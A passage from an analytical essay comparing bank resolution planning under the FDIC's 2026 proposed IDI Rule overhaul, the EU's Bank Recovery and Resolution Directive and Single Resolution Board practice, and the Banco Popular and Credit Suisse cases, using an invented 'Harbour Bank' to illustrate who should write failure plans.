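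Hill began by waiving parts of the rule. In April 2025 the FDIC told banks that they no longer had to build their plans around a bridge bank and could describe any strategy that the FDIC might reasonably carry out. It also waived the failure scenario and the credibility standard. It still required banks to be able to set up a virtual data room for possible buyers at short notice.

Banks filed under these lighter terms that July. By June 2026, the FDIC had finished reviewing their submissions and begun testing whether large banks could put accurate data into its data room on time (Hill (2026), in *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*).

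### What the June 2026 proposal would change

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose a rule that would make the waivers permanent and go well beyond them. The rule would remove more than half of the required content and rename what remains a "resolution submission" instead of a plan. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) describes the changes in detail.

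| Item | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Size threshold | Rises from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, then tracks inflation |
| Frequency | Every three years for all banks, with notice of material changes in between |
| The bank's resolution strategy | Dropped |
| Failure scenario | Dropped |
| Valuation | Dropped |
| Businesses that the FDIC could sell separately | Mostly dropped |
| Links with the parent and its other companies | The bank describes them but no longer has to identify obstacles |
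| Derivatives and similar contracts | More detail, including on subsidiaries |
| Map of the bank's computer systems | Added |
| Daily cut-off times for processing deposits and loans | Added |
| Key staff who also work for another company in the group | Added |
| Credibility test | Replaced by a check that the submission meets the requirements |
| Public section | Dropped |

The higher threshold would exempt 16 of the 48 banks the rule covers. For the other 32, the FDIC expects the paperwork for each submission to fall by about half.

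The FDIC's explanation for dropping the strategy and valuation is that it would have to do the same analysis itself before or during a failure. The agency wants to add facts that officials would need within hours. For example, they can't stop or redirect payments without knowing when the bank processes them each day.

If the invented Harbour Bank were large enough to file, an FDIC official who arrived on a Friday evening would know when the day's payments closed and which engineers also worked for the parent company. She would also have a map showing that the payments software ran on the parent's servers. She would no longer get a long account of how Harbour might be sold in an imaginary recession, but the operational details would be more useful to her.

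But Harbour would no longer have to explain why its dependence on the parent could obstruct a sale. A detailed map might show the database that it shares with the parent's credit card business, but not that separating the two would take four months. Harbour's staff would be most likely to work that out if they had to plan the sale. A bank discovers some of the important facts by trying to write a strategy, so it can't hand over a complete list of them and leave the strategy to others.

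Without the credibility test, the FDIC would no longer grade Harbour's strategy, so Harbour would have less reason to make its weaknesses look manageable, but also less reason to fix them. Under Title I, Wells Fargo repaired its plan within months of receiving a penalty. The proposal would remove the threat of a similar finding under the IDI Rule.

### A discount for being ready

The FDIC wants to replace some of that pressure with a financial incentive. Banks pay regular premiums into the deposit insurance fund, and a separate proposal would lower the premium rate for large banks that show they are ready for resolution. To qualify, a bank would have to fill a virtual data room within a set time and give the FDIC access to its internal systems or outside service providers.

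The discount would be up to one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point, according to the FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026). A bank with $200 billion in liabilities that the FDIC charges for would save $20 million a year with the full discount, which could pay for a good deal of work on its data.

This approach tests whether a bank can do what it claims in its written plan. Hill has made the same point about lists of key employees, arguing that a list in an old plan is less valuable than a bank's ability to produce an accurate one on the day it fails. A bank with disordered records would have more trouble hiding them in a timed test than in a written plan.

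The test would be optional, which is a weakness. A well-run bank could collect the discount for work it had mostly done already, while a bank with disordered records might decide that the saving wasn't worth the expense or embarrassment. The FDIC would then know least about the banks that were hardest to take over. It could instead require the test and keep the discount as a reward for doing well, but the proposal would drop the IDI Rule's existing expectations for testing.

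Gould supported putting the idea out for comment but had a different worry. In a statement to the board, *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he recalled a breach of bank data at his own agency and said regulators should be clear about how they use and protect the data they collect. The worry would be greater for an AI developer if the files included model weights or details of its security.

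### The case for taking the strategy away from banks

As early as April 2023, Hill doubted the value of "detailed descriptions of hypothetical failure scenarios that are extremely unlikely to happen". He argued that the FDIC and the available buyers, rather than the bank itself, will decide how to sell a failed bank. A bank's managers cannot know years ahead who will be bidding or what the bidders will want.

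This is a strong argument against treating a bank's strategy as a forecast, but a weaker one against having the bank write a strategy as an exercise. Working through an invented scenario can still reveal that two businesses share a database, even if the bank eventually fails for some other reason.

Gould objects to the existing rule on principle. He voted for the proposal because it recognised that the FDIC should not "outsource its resolution responsibilities to banks", though he wants further cuts. He also doubts that the existing rule is lawful, because Congress expressly required Title I plans, whereas the FDIC based the IDI Rule on more general powers. He complains too that the rule lets the FDIC influence the daily business of banks that other agencies supervise.

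Gould is less persuasive when he suggests that planning may have made the FDIC worse at its job. He cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that resolving failed banks cost at least $45 billion more than it should have over fifteen years, mostly because the process had become less efficient. But by Gould's own account, costs began to rise with the financial crisis, several years before the FDIC required any plans. Staff who reviewed plans might have been more useful elsewhere, but the estimate doesn't show that.

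The ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) reports that Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the focus on operational information.

### The risk of losing preparation

Two months after the vote, *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that some approved of the lighter requirements but that "concerns linger". The FDIC's history gives some reason for concern. It suspended the plans in 2018 to improve the rule, and in the spring of 2022, when it put SVB and Signature on its watch list, it was still waiting for the first plans of the new round. The pause left the FDIC with less to work from when the banks failed, though it did not cause the failures.

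The threshold raises a similar problem. Signature had $110 billion in assets when it failed, only slightly more than the proposed minimum. A bank just below that minimum could quickly grow past it, or cause trouble without ever reaching it.

The proposal would relieve banks of writing a strategy, and the most serious risk is that the FDIC won't have the staff to write a good one in their place. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026) reports a warning from the agency's inspector general that steep staff cuts could weaken its ability to resolve failed banks. Hill has tried to compensate by training staff from other divisions to help in a crisis. That should help the agency handle a sudden failure, but it would do less for the slow work of learning how a particular bank operates.

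The FDIC has also proposed taking back other work. Since 2016 it has required banks with at least two million deposit accounts to build systems that calculate how much of each customer's money is insured. In October 2026 its board voted unanimously to propose ending that requirement, which applies to 31 banks (Gayed, 2026, *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks*). The case for this change resembles the case for dropping bank-written strategies, since determining insurance coverage is the FDIC's job. But at the end of 2023 the FDIC ranked its work on those calculations as its most urgent technology gap, so it will need to show that it can do them as quickly as a modern bank failure requires.

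### A step towards the European model

Cleary Gottlieb says the proposal would move the US closer to the EU's arrangement, because banks would supply operational facts and the FDIC would take on more responsibility for strategy. The firm adds that significant differences would remain.

The change is a little smaller than it looks, because the FDIC was already drafting its own strategies and only the bank's competing version would disappear. That would save duplicated work, but duplication can be useful when the two drafters know different things. If Harbour's plan allowed four months for separating its database and the FDIC's plan allowed a weekend, officials would know to check that step. With only the FDIC's draft, they might not find the mistake until they tried to sell the bank.

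The US would also be adopting the European division of labour, in which the authority writes the plan, without a required check on the plan's credibility. Under the IDI Rule, the FDIC judges a strategy that the bank wrote. If the FDIC wrote the only strategy, its inspector general could still examine its preparations, as happened after the 2023 failures, but no outside body would routinely have to approve each bank's plan.

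### What happens next

As of early December 2026, the FDIC had not issued a final rule. Comments closed on 31 August. Under the proposal, the first new submissions would be due no earlier than 270 days after a final rule took effect, so if that happened on 1 March 2027, none would be due before late November. The FDIC has excused every bank covered by the current rule from filing in 2027. This resembles the 2018 pause, although the FDIC is better placed this time because it has recent submissions from many of the banks.

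Cleary Gottlieb warns banks that the agencies could make similar cuts to the hypothetical analysis in Title I plans. Hill has also asked whether the largest groups should have to file under both systems, since the FDIC would never take over their insured banks if their single point of entry strategies worked.

The agencies have less freedom to change who writes a Title I plan, because the Dodd-Frank Act requires the company to submit one. Even Gould accepts that this must continue. The agencies can make the plans shorter and less frequent, but only Congress could exempt the largest banking groups from writing them.

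## The European Union: the authority writes the plan

The FDIC wants to take on work that EU resolution authorities have been doing for about a decade. The 2014 Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive makes them responsible for writing each bank's resolution plan. But in practice, the bank writes many of the documents that officials would use in a crisis.

### What the directive asks of each side

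Under the directive, supervisors such as the European Central Bank (ECB) oversee a bank while it is running, and resolution authorities prepare for its failure.

Article 5 requires the bank to write its own recovery plan and update it at least once a year. The plan may not count on a government rescue. The supervisor has six months to review it and must pass it to the resolution authority, which can recommend changes if any step would make the bank harder to resolve later. For instance, a bank might plan to raise cash by selling the one subsidiary a buyer would want.

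Article 10 makes the authority responsible for the resolution plan. The plan has to explain how the authority could use its powers and separate the bank's critical functions from the rest, and how long each important step would take. It also has to show how resolution could be funded without a bailout or emergency central bank loans, though it can include the resolution fund that banks pay into. The authority reviews the plan at least once a year. The bank has a right to see only a summary, even though it may attach an opinion to the plan.

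Article 10 lets the authority require the bank to help draft the plan, and Article 11 lets it demand cooperation and all the information it needs. The bank must also promptly report any change that would make the plan out of date. However, *What needs to be done to improve the efficiency of the resolution* (Restoy and Walters, 2026) explains that the Single Resolution Board may request information from a bank only if it can't get it from the ECB or the national authorities. This saves banks from answering the same questions twice, and it means that the Board's planners learn about a bank partly from files that supervisors collected for other purposes.

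Under Article 15, the authority judges resolvability while drafting the plan. A bank is resolvable if the authority could feasibly and credibly either put it through ordinary insolvency or resolve it, while keeping critical functions going and avoiding serious harm to the financial system. If a bank is not resolvable, the authority must tell the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common technical rules for the EU's bank regulators.

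Several authorities can write plans for a cross-border group. The authorities responsible for its subsidiaries have four months to agree on a plan with the authority responsible for the parent. If they can't agree, the parent's authority decides, but an authority that disagrees may write a separate plan for the part of the group in its own country.

### Removing an obstacle

If the authority finds a serious obstacle to resolution (a "substantive impediment"), Article 17 gives the bank the first chance to fix it. The bank has four months to propose a remedy, or two weeks if the problem is a shortage of the capital and debt that would absorb its losses. If the authority thinks the proposal is inadequate, it can order other measures, such as new service agreements, a different legal structure or the sale of assets. The bank then has a month to explain how it will comply.

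Suppose the invented Harbour Bank were in the EU, and the authority told it on 1 July 2027 that the database it shares with its parent's credit card business was a substantive impediment. Harbour would have until 1 November to propose a remedy. If it offered only a better services agreement, the authority could order it to separate the systems, perhaps before the end of the year. In the American example, two and a half years passed between the agencies' finding and the earliest date they could order a sale.

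The European procedure makes good use of the bank's knowledge by letting Harbour's engineers suggest the cheapest repair. But if the authority wants a different remedy, it has to show why the bank's would fail and why its own is proportionate, and the bank can appeal. Officials would therefore have to win a technical argument with the people who built the systems and know them better.

The directive also suspends the authority's duty to draw up a plan until the two sides agree on a remedy or the authority imposes one, so a bank with a serious obstacle could go without an updated plan in the meantime.

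### A year at the Single Resolution Board

The Board follows this division of work for the euro area's largest banks and some other cross-border groups. The Single Resolution Board's *SRB Work Programme 2026* (2025) counts 117 banking groups and projects 105 plans from the planning cycle that began in April 2026. For seven of the remaining groups, another EU authority adopts the main plan and the Board contributes. National authorities plan for about 1,845 smaller banks but have earmarked only around 70 for resolution.

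An "internal resolution team" of staff from the Board and the relevant national authorities handles each large bank. The cycle starts on 1 April, once the banks have sent in their annual data. The team updates the existing plan, assesses the bank's resolvability and calculates how much loss-absorbing capital and debt the bank must have. The Board then reviews the draft internally and consults the ECB. For 16 of the groups, authorities from other countries must also try to reach a joint decision. The Board then approves the plan, sends the bank its summary and tells the national authorities what they must implement.

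The Board adopts the plans in three batches, and some slip into the following year. It might therefore adopt a plan from the 2026 cycle in early 2027, based largely on data the bank sent before April 2026. Harbour could have moved its payments system to a new supplier in the meantime. The law requires Harbour to report such a change if it affects the plan, but someone at the bank has to realise that it does.

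The Board began with very few people for this job. Bruegel's *Bad News and Good News for the Single Resolution Board* records 35 staff in March 2015 and 171 at the end of 2016. The Single Resolution Board's *The Single Resolution Mechanism* (2016) lists 129 banking groups in its workload in June 2016. That was little more than one person per group, including those who worked on personnel, finance and the resolution fund. The Board aimed to have 350 staff in 2018, or about three for each of today's groups. National authorities lend the teams more people, but the teams are still small for learning how a large bank works.

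### How much the bank still writes

The Board makes up for this partly by asking banks to write more. The Single Resolution Board's *Consultations and requests to industry* lists what it may request in 2027. The main items are:

| What the bank sends | What it covers | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Work programme | How the bank will meet the Board's priorities, with deadlines and a budget | Every year |
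| Data templates | Standard information for resolution planning | Every year |
| Test reports | The outcome of each test in the bank's programme | Usually several a year |
| Self-assessment | The bank's grades for its own readiness | Every two years |
| Bail-in playbook | How to write off shares and convert debt | Every three years if the Board has no serious concerns |
| Separability report and transfer playbook | How to split off parts of the bank and hand them over | Same |
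| Trading wind-down plan and playbook | How to close the bank's trading positions in an orderly way | Same |
| Valuation playbook | How to produce the figures for valuing the bank | Same |
| Communication plan | What to tell customers, staff and markets | Same |

Some of these apply only to certain banks. A bank files a bail-in playbook, for example, if its resolution strategy includes a bail-in.

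The Board's team still chooses the strategy, sets the loss-absorbing requirement and gives the final grade. But the bank supplies much of the practical detail, including many of the instructions for carrying out the Board's decisions. An official conducting a bail-in over a weekend would depend on the bank's data and on a playbook its staff had written.

An advantage of this arrangement is that it gives banks less freedom to avoid the difficult parts of planning. A US bank writing a living will can choose a strategy that makes its problems look small, whereas a European bank has to explain how it would carry out a strategy chosen by the authority. The European bank can still make the work sound easier than it is.

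The arrangement also lets an authority use a firm's knowledge without showing the firm the whole plan, although a firm that had to write a transfer playbook could probably guess the strategy.

The self-assessment is more worrying, because it lets the bank help judge the plan as well as supply it. In December 2024, the Single Resolution Board published a consultation draft of its *Operational guidance for banks on resolvability self-assessment*, which describes the bank's report as the "starting point" for the authority's own assessment. The bank grades each of its capabilities as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. It has to justify each grade, list any tests it has run and say how it will close the gaps. A senior executive signs the report. The resolution team then compares the report with other evidence, notes where it disagrees with the bank and enters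 its own conclusions in a "heatmap".

Some of the grades banks give themselves would be hard to fake for long. To rate itself compliant on bail-in data, a bank must be able to produce complete and accurate figures for four classes of capital and debt, to a standard that would support a bail-in over a resolution weekend. If it can do this only for the most junior classes, it is materially non-compliant. An official could test this on any weekend. Other criteria are easier to grade generously, such as whether a board member has shown "active involvement" in resolution planning.

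A small team that starts from the bank's answers will probably spend most of its time checking them, which works well for catching exaggeration but poorly for finding something the bank never mentioned. Harbour might truthfully grade its payment contracts as compliant and still leave out the shared database. The draft guidance expects banks to consider how changes to their computer systems affect resolvability, which would help if Harbour's staff saw the connection.

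The Single Resolution Board's *SRB publishes the list of consultations and requests to the industry* describes an "ongoing shift towards bank-led testing and resolvability assessment". The resolution team still decides which tests a bank must run, and the bank's report must record whether officials or other independent observers were present. The teams also hold "deep-dives" into particular subjects. In 2025 the Board began inspecting banks on site, according to its *SRB 2025 Annual Report stresses progress on crisis readiness*. Inspectors can ask an engineer what happens when a server fails, for example, and the answer may raise questions that the templates don't include.

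### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, has published two special reports on the Board's planning. They are some of the best evidence of what can go wrong when an authority writes the plan.

The first, special report 23/2017, concluded that the Board had not been ready to do its job during its first year and a half with full powers. According to Bruegel's summary, the Board had left out many essential parts of its planning, had not settled how to divide the work with national authorities, and was getting too little information from the ECB. It had carried out one practice exercise, in 2016, without involving the national authorities that would have to implement a real resolution.

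Many of these problems arose because the organisation was new, but the auditors also blamed some on avoidable mistakes, such as slow hiring and unrealistic targets for finishing plans. A bank that writes its own plan already employs people who understand its business, whereas an authority has to recruit and train its drafters first, and its plans are worse until it has done so.

The second report, special report 01/2021, found progress. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECA special report resolution planning in the SRM* (2021), the 2018 plans met 60% of the rulebook's requirements, up from 14% for the 2016 plans. Plans still arrived late, and the Board had updated few of them. The auditors also noted that national authorities had slightly reduced the staff they contributed while the total was growing.

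These percentages measure whether a plan contained what the rules require. A plan that meets every requirement could still fail, but one that omits 40% of them has probably left out something important.

The auditors' other complaint, which bears more directly on authorship, was that the Board had refrained from identifying substantive impediments although the rules required it to, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors identifies shortcomings in bank resolution planning*. Without a formal finding, the Board couldn't begin the Article 17 procedure or order a bank to remove an impediment. In the same period, US agencies publicly rejected several banks' plans and restricted Wells Fargo.

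The Board may simply have been giving banks time. It let them build up the expected capabilities gradually, until the end of 2023, and may have seen little point in making a formal finding against a bank that was on schedule. But an authority also has its own reasons to avoid such a finding. It would be declaring that its own plan might not work, and the bank could appeal. American regulators can reject a living will without criticising their own work, because the bank wrote it.

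An outside auditor can correct for this if it can see the files. In 2020, seven national audit offices, including those of Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, examined the plans that national authorities had written for medium-sized and small banks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Results of a parallel audit of supreme audit institions on banking resolution* (2020) reports that the offices couldn't carry out their audits properly because they couldn't inspect all the documents they needed. There is very little outside pressure on an authority to improve its plans when it writes and judges them itself and keeps them from auditors.

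Restoy and Walters report that every significant bank in the banking union now has a plan, and the Single Resolution Board says the national authorities have covered the smaller banks with only minor exceptions. The Board has moved its attention from writing plans to testing whether people can use them. According to MLex's *Banks face further work on valuation, crisis transfers, EU resolution body says* (2026), the Board reported in July 2026 that banks had improved in every area between 2023 and 2025 but still had gaps in valuation and in their ability to separate or transfer businesses. The Board is judging banks whose plans it writes, but admitting the gaps makes its judgement more believable. Both gaps would matter a great deal if the Board had to sell a bank quickly.

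### Banco Popular

The Board had to do this in June 2017. Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, had been losing deposits for weeks. On 6 June the ECB concluded that the bank was failing or likely to fail because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. By the next morning Santander, a larger Spanish bank, had bought it for one euro.

The Board had adopted a plan for Popular only six months earlier. The plan's preferred strategy was a bail-in, in which investors would absorb the losses and Popular would stay in business as a separate bank. A bail-in can restore a bank's capital over a weekend. But it brings in no cash, and Popular's immediate problem was that customers were withdrawing their money. Santander could fund the bank from the moment it opened, and customers had a reason to trust the new owner.

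EU law allowed the Board to depart from its resolution plan. The Board has to follow the plan unless it concludes that another approach would achieve the objectives of resolution more effectively. That gives a European plan more legal weight than a US living will, which nobody has to follow.

Popular had already been looking for a buyer, independently of the Board's plan, so Santander knew enough about the bank to make an offer in record time. Bruegel says there was "a strong element of luck" in the case and credits the Board with admitting it. The losses also stopped short of the bank's senior creditors, which spared the Board a harder decision. If Popular's managers had not tried to sell the bank themselves, the Board would have needed to find a buyer during a run, with a plan that focused on something else.

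The plan was probably still useful, because a sale like this uses much of the same preparation as a bail-in. According to Restoy and Walters, the Board wrote off all of Popular's shares, wrote off or converted its other capital instruments, and transferred the newly issued shares to Santander. Anyone planning a bail-in would already have had to work out which instruments to write off and in what order. Under the Single Resolution Board's 2016 guide, planners also identify a bank's critical functions before they choose a strategy. Officials need that analysis for any strategy, because they can put a bank into resolution only if the public interest requires it.

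Popular's plan came from the 2016 round, whose plans met only 14% of the rulebook's requirements. Although Popular's resolution went well, it is therefore weak evidence that authorities write good plans. It is better evidence that an authority can successfully depart from its plan when the right buyer is available.

The Board sent its resolution scheme to the European Commission at 5.13 in the morning, and the Commission endorsed it at 6.30. Restoy and Walters attribute this speed to the Commission's officials, who had helped prepare the scheme and had observed the Board's meeting. Taking part in the preparation helped these officials more than reading a finished plan could have, because they already knew the scheme when it arrived.

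Popular's former shareholders and creditors sued. The EU's General Court rejected five test cases in June 2022, and the European Court of Auditors said that year that the judgments had reduced the financial risk from the litigation. In June 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set aside one of those five judgments on a procedural point. It held that the claimants should have challenged the Commission's decision, not the Board's scheme alone, because the scheme took legal effect only when the Commission endorsed it.

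One body wrote the scheme and another made it binding, because EU law limits how much discretion the Commission and the member governments can give an agency like the Board. The court cases settled who had to answer for the decision and whether it was lawful. The judges did not need to decide whether the plan had prepared the Board well, and the fact that the sale was lawful doesn't show that it had.

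### Shorter plans with a second strategy

Popular shows the risk of preparing thoroughly for a single strategy. In March 2026 the EBA sent the Commission a revision of the detailed rules on what resolution plans contain, and the Commission had three months to decide whether to endorse it. The Council of the European Union's *EBA draft RTS amending resolution plans and resolution colleges* (2026) reproduces the revision.

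The revision would make plans shorter. Each plan would open with the authority's preferred strategy, the reasons for it and its main steps, then cover the bank's ability to support that strategy under seven headings, including funding, information systems and communication. Authorities could update one part without rewriting the rest. Plans for banks that would go through ordinary insolvency would contain much less.

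Authorities would choose a strategy in three steps:

1. Decide whether to resolve the group through its parent company alone or through several companies separately.
2. Decide which tools to use, such as a bail-in, a sale or a bridge bank.
3. Decide whether the plan needs a variant, meaning an alternative version of the strategy.

The directive already requires plans to describe different strategies for different scenarios, and the Board's draft guidance on self-assessment refers to variants. The revision would require authorities to consider a variant whenever they choose a strategy, and to assess how the bank's readiness for the variant differs from its readiness for the preferred strategy.

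The authority's choice of strategy determines what the bank has to investigate. Suppose the Board planned only a bail-in for Harbour. Harbour would write a bail-in playbook but might never have to write a separability report, because the Board asks for one only if the strategy involves a transfer. Nobody would discover that splitting the payments database takes four months. If Harbour then suffered a run like Popular's and the Board tried to sell it without its parent, the buyer would discover the problem. If the plan included a sale as a variant, Harbour's engineers would have a reason to look for the problem beforehand.

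More variants also mean more work, and a shorter plan has less room for each. The Board would have to avoid writing a variant as an untested paragraph. The Board has made separating and transferring businesses a priority for banks in 2026, and many of its own practice exercises that year deal with selling a failing bank. Even so, Restoy and Walters found that only a minority of the Board's banks had a transfer-based strategy, although authorities worldwide rely heavily on transfers to deal with failing banks.

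## Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank UK: authority-written plans in a crisis

In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a resolution of Credit Suisse, one of the country's two global banks, ready to sign, but they arranged for the other, UBS, to take it over instead. Nine days earlier, the Bank of England had announced that it would put the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank into insolvency, but it sold the bank over the weekend. Like Banco Popular's sale, both cases show an authority departing from its own plan. The Credit Suisse case also lets us compare plans by different authors, because the bank wrote some of its plans and the authority wrote another.

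### Four plans for one bank

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority, FINMA, supervises banks and is also their resolution authority. According to FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023), a large Swiss bank writes its own recovery plan and a "Swiss emergency plan" for its essential domestic services, while FINMA writes the resolution plan for the whole group. Credit Suisse also had to file living wills in the United States.

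| Plan | Author | What it covered | Last verdict before March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | Credit Suisse | How the bank would save itself | FINMA approved it but wanted improvements |
| Swiss emergency plan | Credit Suisse | Keeping Swiss deposits and payments going if the group faced insolvency | FINMA considered it ready to use |
| Global resolution plan | FINMA | Recapitalising, restructuring or liquidating the whole group | FINMA gave the bank the maximum rebate for being resolvable |
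| US living will | Credit Suisse | Bankruptcy of the US operations | US regulators found two deficiencies |

FINMA assessed Credit Suisse's plans favourably without establishing that they would work. It approved a recovery plan if the plan met the legal requirements, without confirming that the bank could carry it out. Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that the bank had earned "full marks" for its resolution planning a few months before its rescue. But FINMA had said only that the bank had made progress on liquidity and bail-in, and had yet to test in depth whether the preparations worked. It had nevertheless rewarded that progress with the largest rebate the rules allowed on the bank's loss-absorbing capital, which let Credit Suisse hold less of the capital that a resolution would use up.

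American regulators were harsher, and in December 2022 they found deficiencies in how Credit Suisse forecast its cash flows and governed its US planning, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022). Lang reported for Reuters that the living will had too little detail for them to judge whether it was feasible, and that its faults made them question the bank's commitment to its own strategy. They also wanted the bank to check any future claim that it had fixed such faults, according to American Banker's *Regulators flag problems with Credit Suisse and BNP's living wills*. The public part of that plan, Credit Suisse's *2021 Resolution Plan* (2021), called resolution planning "a core component of our strength". The bank had until 31 May 2023 to submit a revised plan, according to Banking Dive, but it agreed to the UBS takeover more than two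 months earlier.

The American regulators considered a bankruptcy of the US operations, while FINMA considered a bail-in of the whole group under a plan it had written itself. But one of the American criticisms also proved relevant to the Swiss. After the crisis, FINMA decided to examine more closely whether banks could produce accurate cash forecasts in time.

### The bank would not carry out its own recovery plan

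FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports that in April 2022, with losses mounting, FINMA told Credit Suisse's board to prepare concrete emergency measures. The bank began to carry out parts of its recovery plan only after several more requests.

The plan was too optimistic. It relied on prices for the bank's businesses that nobody would pay in the conditions of 2022, and some of the businesses had no ready buyer. The managers also refused to take steps that would have cut into their main strategy, such as selling parts of the wealth management division or floating part of the Swiss bank on the stock market. When customers began withdrawing money rapidly that October, the managers made little use of the plan's options for shrinking the bank. They also declined emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank because they feared borrowing would alarm customers further.

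This is strong evidence of what can go wrong when a firm writes its own plan. The optimistic prices are the kind of drafting fault that US regulators criticised in 2014. The refusals are a different problem, because managers may never choose an option even if the bank has described it accurately. FINMA had noticed weaknesses for years and asked the bank to correct them, but kept approving the plan.

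FINMA also told Credit Suisse to prepare for a sale by listing possible buyers and filling a virtual data room. The bank moved slowly, and FINMA had to intervene several times before the work was done. FINMA says that without the data room, UBS could hardly have examined the bank in the few days it had.

### How FINMA's plan became usable

The resolution that FINMA had ready in March 2023 went well beyond its ordinary planning. Customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion from Credit Suisse in October 2022, and FINMA began drafting the legal order and a detailed restructuring plan in the middle of that month. It had previously assumed it would have two to four weeks to finish its documents once failure looked possible, but it now aimed to be ready within seven to ten days.

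In November, FINMA tested the plan's figures with live data from the bank. Seventy people from the Swiss, American and British authorities took part, and FINMA judged the bank's data good. By early February 2023 it considered the documents 90% ready.

The plan would have cancelled all of Credit Suisse's shares, written off about CHF 16 billion of its riskiest bonds (AT1 bonds), and turned more than CHF 50 billion of other bonds into new shares. The regulator would have replaced the chair of the board, appointed an agent to oversee the restructuring, and had the bank dispose of most of its investment bank. FINMA had already used an executive search firm to find a new chair.

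FINMA finished the plan while other officials negotiated with UBS. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) describes the negotiations day by day, and readers can compare it with FINMA's account of the restructuring.

| Day in March 2023 | The restructuring | The merger |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 15 | FINMA tells Credit Suisse to check and improve the plan | UBS gives officials a page of conditions |
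| Thursday 16 | FINMA asks the bank to fill in current figures | The two banks' first call is inconclusive |
| Friday 17 | Credit Suisse sends its comments | Officials tell Credit Suisse to choose between UBS and liquidation |
| Saturday 18 | FINMA sends English drafts to foreign authorities | UBS and the officials agree terms, and Credit Suisse hears of an offer of CHF 1 billion |
| Sunday 19 | The documents are ready for signature | Credit Suisse accepts CHF 3 billion in UBS shares |

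FINMA wrote the plan, but it relied on Credit Suisse for the figures and asked the bank to correct the draft. The bank sent its comments only under pressure and had less than two days to prepare them, which is very little time to discover something like the database that the invented Harbour Bank shares with its parent. Still, FINMA could use the bank's knowledge this way without letting it choose the strategy. The November test was probably more useful, because there was still time to fix any problems it revealed.

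### Why the government chose UBS

The merger needed a great deal of public help. The government used emergency powers to stop the shareholders of both banks from voting on it. It also promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS bore the first CHF 5 billion. Altogether, the government and the Swiss National Bank made CHF 257 billion available in loans and guarantees, of which the central bank lent CHF 168 billion. UBS ended the loss guarantee that August without using it.

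The officials' main concern was confidence. The Credit Suisse group met its capital requirements throughout, and its immediate problem was that customers were leaving. FINMA's plan would have raised the bank's core capital to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, but it wouldn't have brought in any cash. On Monday, customers would still have been dealing with a bank whose name was damaged, whereas under the merger they would be dealing with UBS.

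FINMA also compared what would happen if each option failed. If the merger had failed, the authorities could still have used Credit Suisse's loss-absorbing bonds in a resolution, whereas a failed restructuring would already have used up those bonds and left only bankruptcy. This is the best argument for choosing the merger, because it holds even if the restructuring was more likely than not to work.

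Other reasons were that several US banks had just failed and that nobody had ever bailed in a bank of global importance. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want Switzerland to experiment by becoming the first country to close such a bank.

The danger may have been smaller than ministers feared. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that, of 13 large investors, most had expected a bail-in and thought Credit Suisse's troubles were specific to the bank. A Swiss expert group heard similar opinions from most of the foreign officials and private institutions it interviewed. But these people were speaking months later, and none of them would have been held responsible for a panic in Zurich. The parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss officials believed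 at the time that their foreign counterparts wanted a merger and expected a serious financial meltdown if Credit Suisse went into liquidation.

Abandoning the plan also changed who bore the losses. Under FINMA's resolution plan, shareholders would have lost everything before any bondholder took a loss. In the merger, shareholders received CHF 3 billion while the AT1 bondholders lost everything. The AT1 contracts allowed this when a bank received public support.

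### Could FINMA have carried out its plan?

FINMA says that it could have ordered the restructuring, and would have done so if the banks had failed to agree that Sunday afternoon. The Financial Stability Board agrees that the plan was an "executable alternative". The American and British authorities had said that they were ready to support a resolution and were confident that it could go ahead.

The same report describes a legal problem that makes this conclusion less certain. American investors held a large portion of the bonds that FINMA would have converted into shares. Under US law, that conversion counts as a sale of securities, so the bank would have had to register the new shares or qualify for an exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, does not confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. The Commission's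 staff also thought that a bank would struggle to prepare the required disclosures over a weekend. FINMA expected its approach to comply with the law, but it accepted that some legal and operational questions would have remained after it signed the order.

So "executable" here means that FINMA could have signed the order and reopened the bank on Monday. Nobody can know whether customers would have stayed. Both bodies also have a stake in whether the plan is judged executable, since FINMA wrote it and the Board wrote the international standard behind it.

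The parliamentary inquiry, which had less reason to defend either, held 79 hearings and concluded that the November exercise had helped make restructuring a viable though risky option. It could not establish what the authorities would have done if the merger talks had collapsed. Besides restructuring, ministers were considering temporary public ownership and even a forced sale to UBS, and they appeared not to have agreed on a "Plan B", which is hard to reconcile with FINMA's certainty.

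Part of the explanation is that FINMA couldn't carry out its plan alone. It had the power to order the restructuring, but the bank would also have needed very large loans, which required a government guarantee. The Financial Stability Board had recommended a permanent arrangement for such loans in 2016. FINMA and the Swiss National Bank wanted one by 2018, but the government settled its main features only in 2022 and had to create the arrangement by emergency decree on 16 March 2023.

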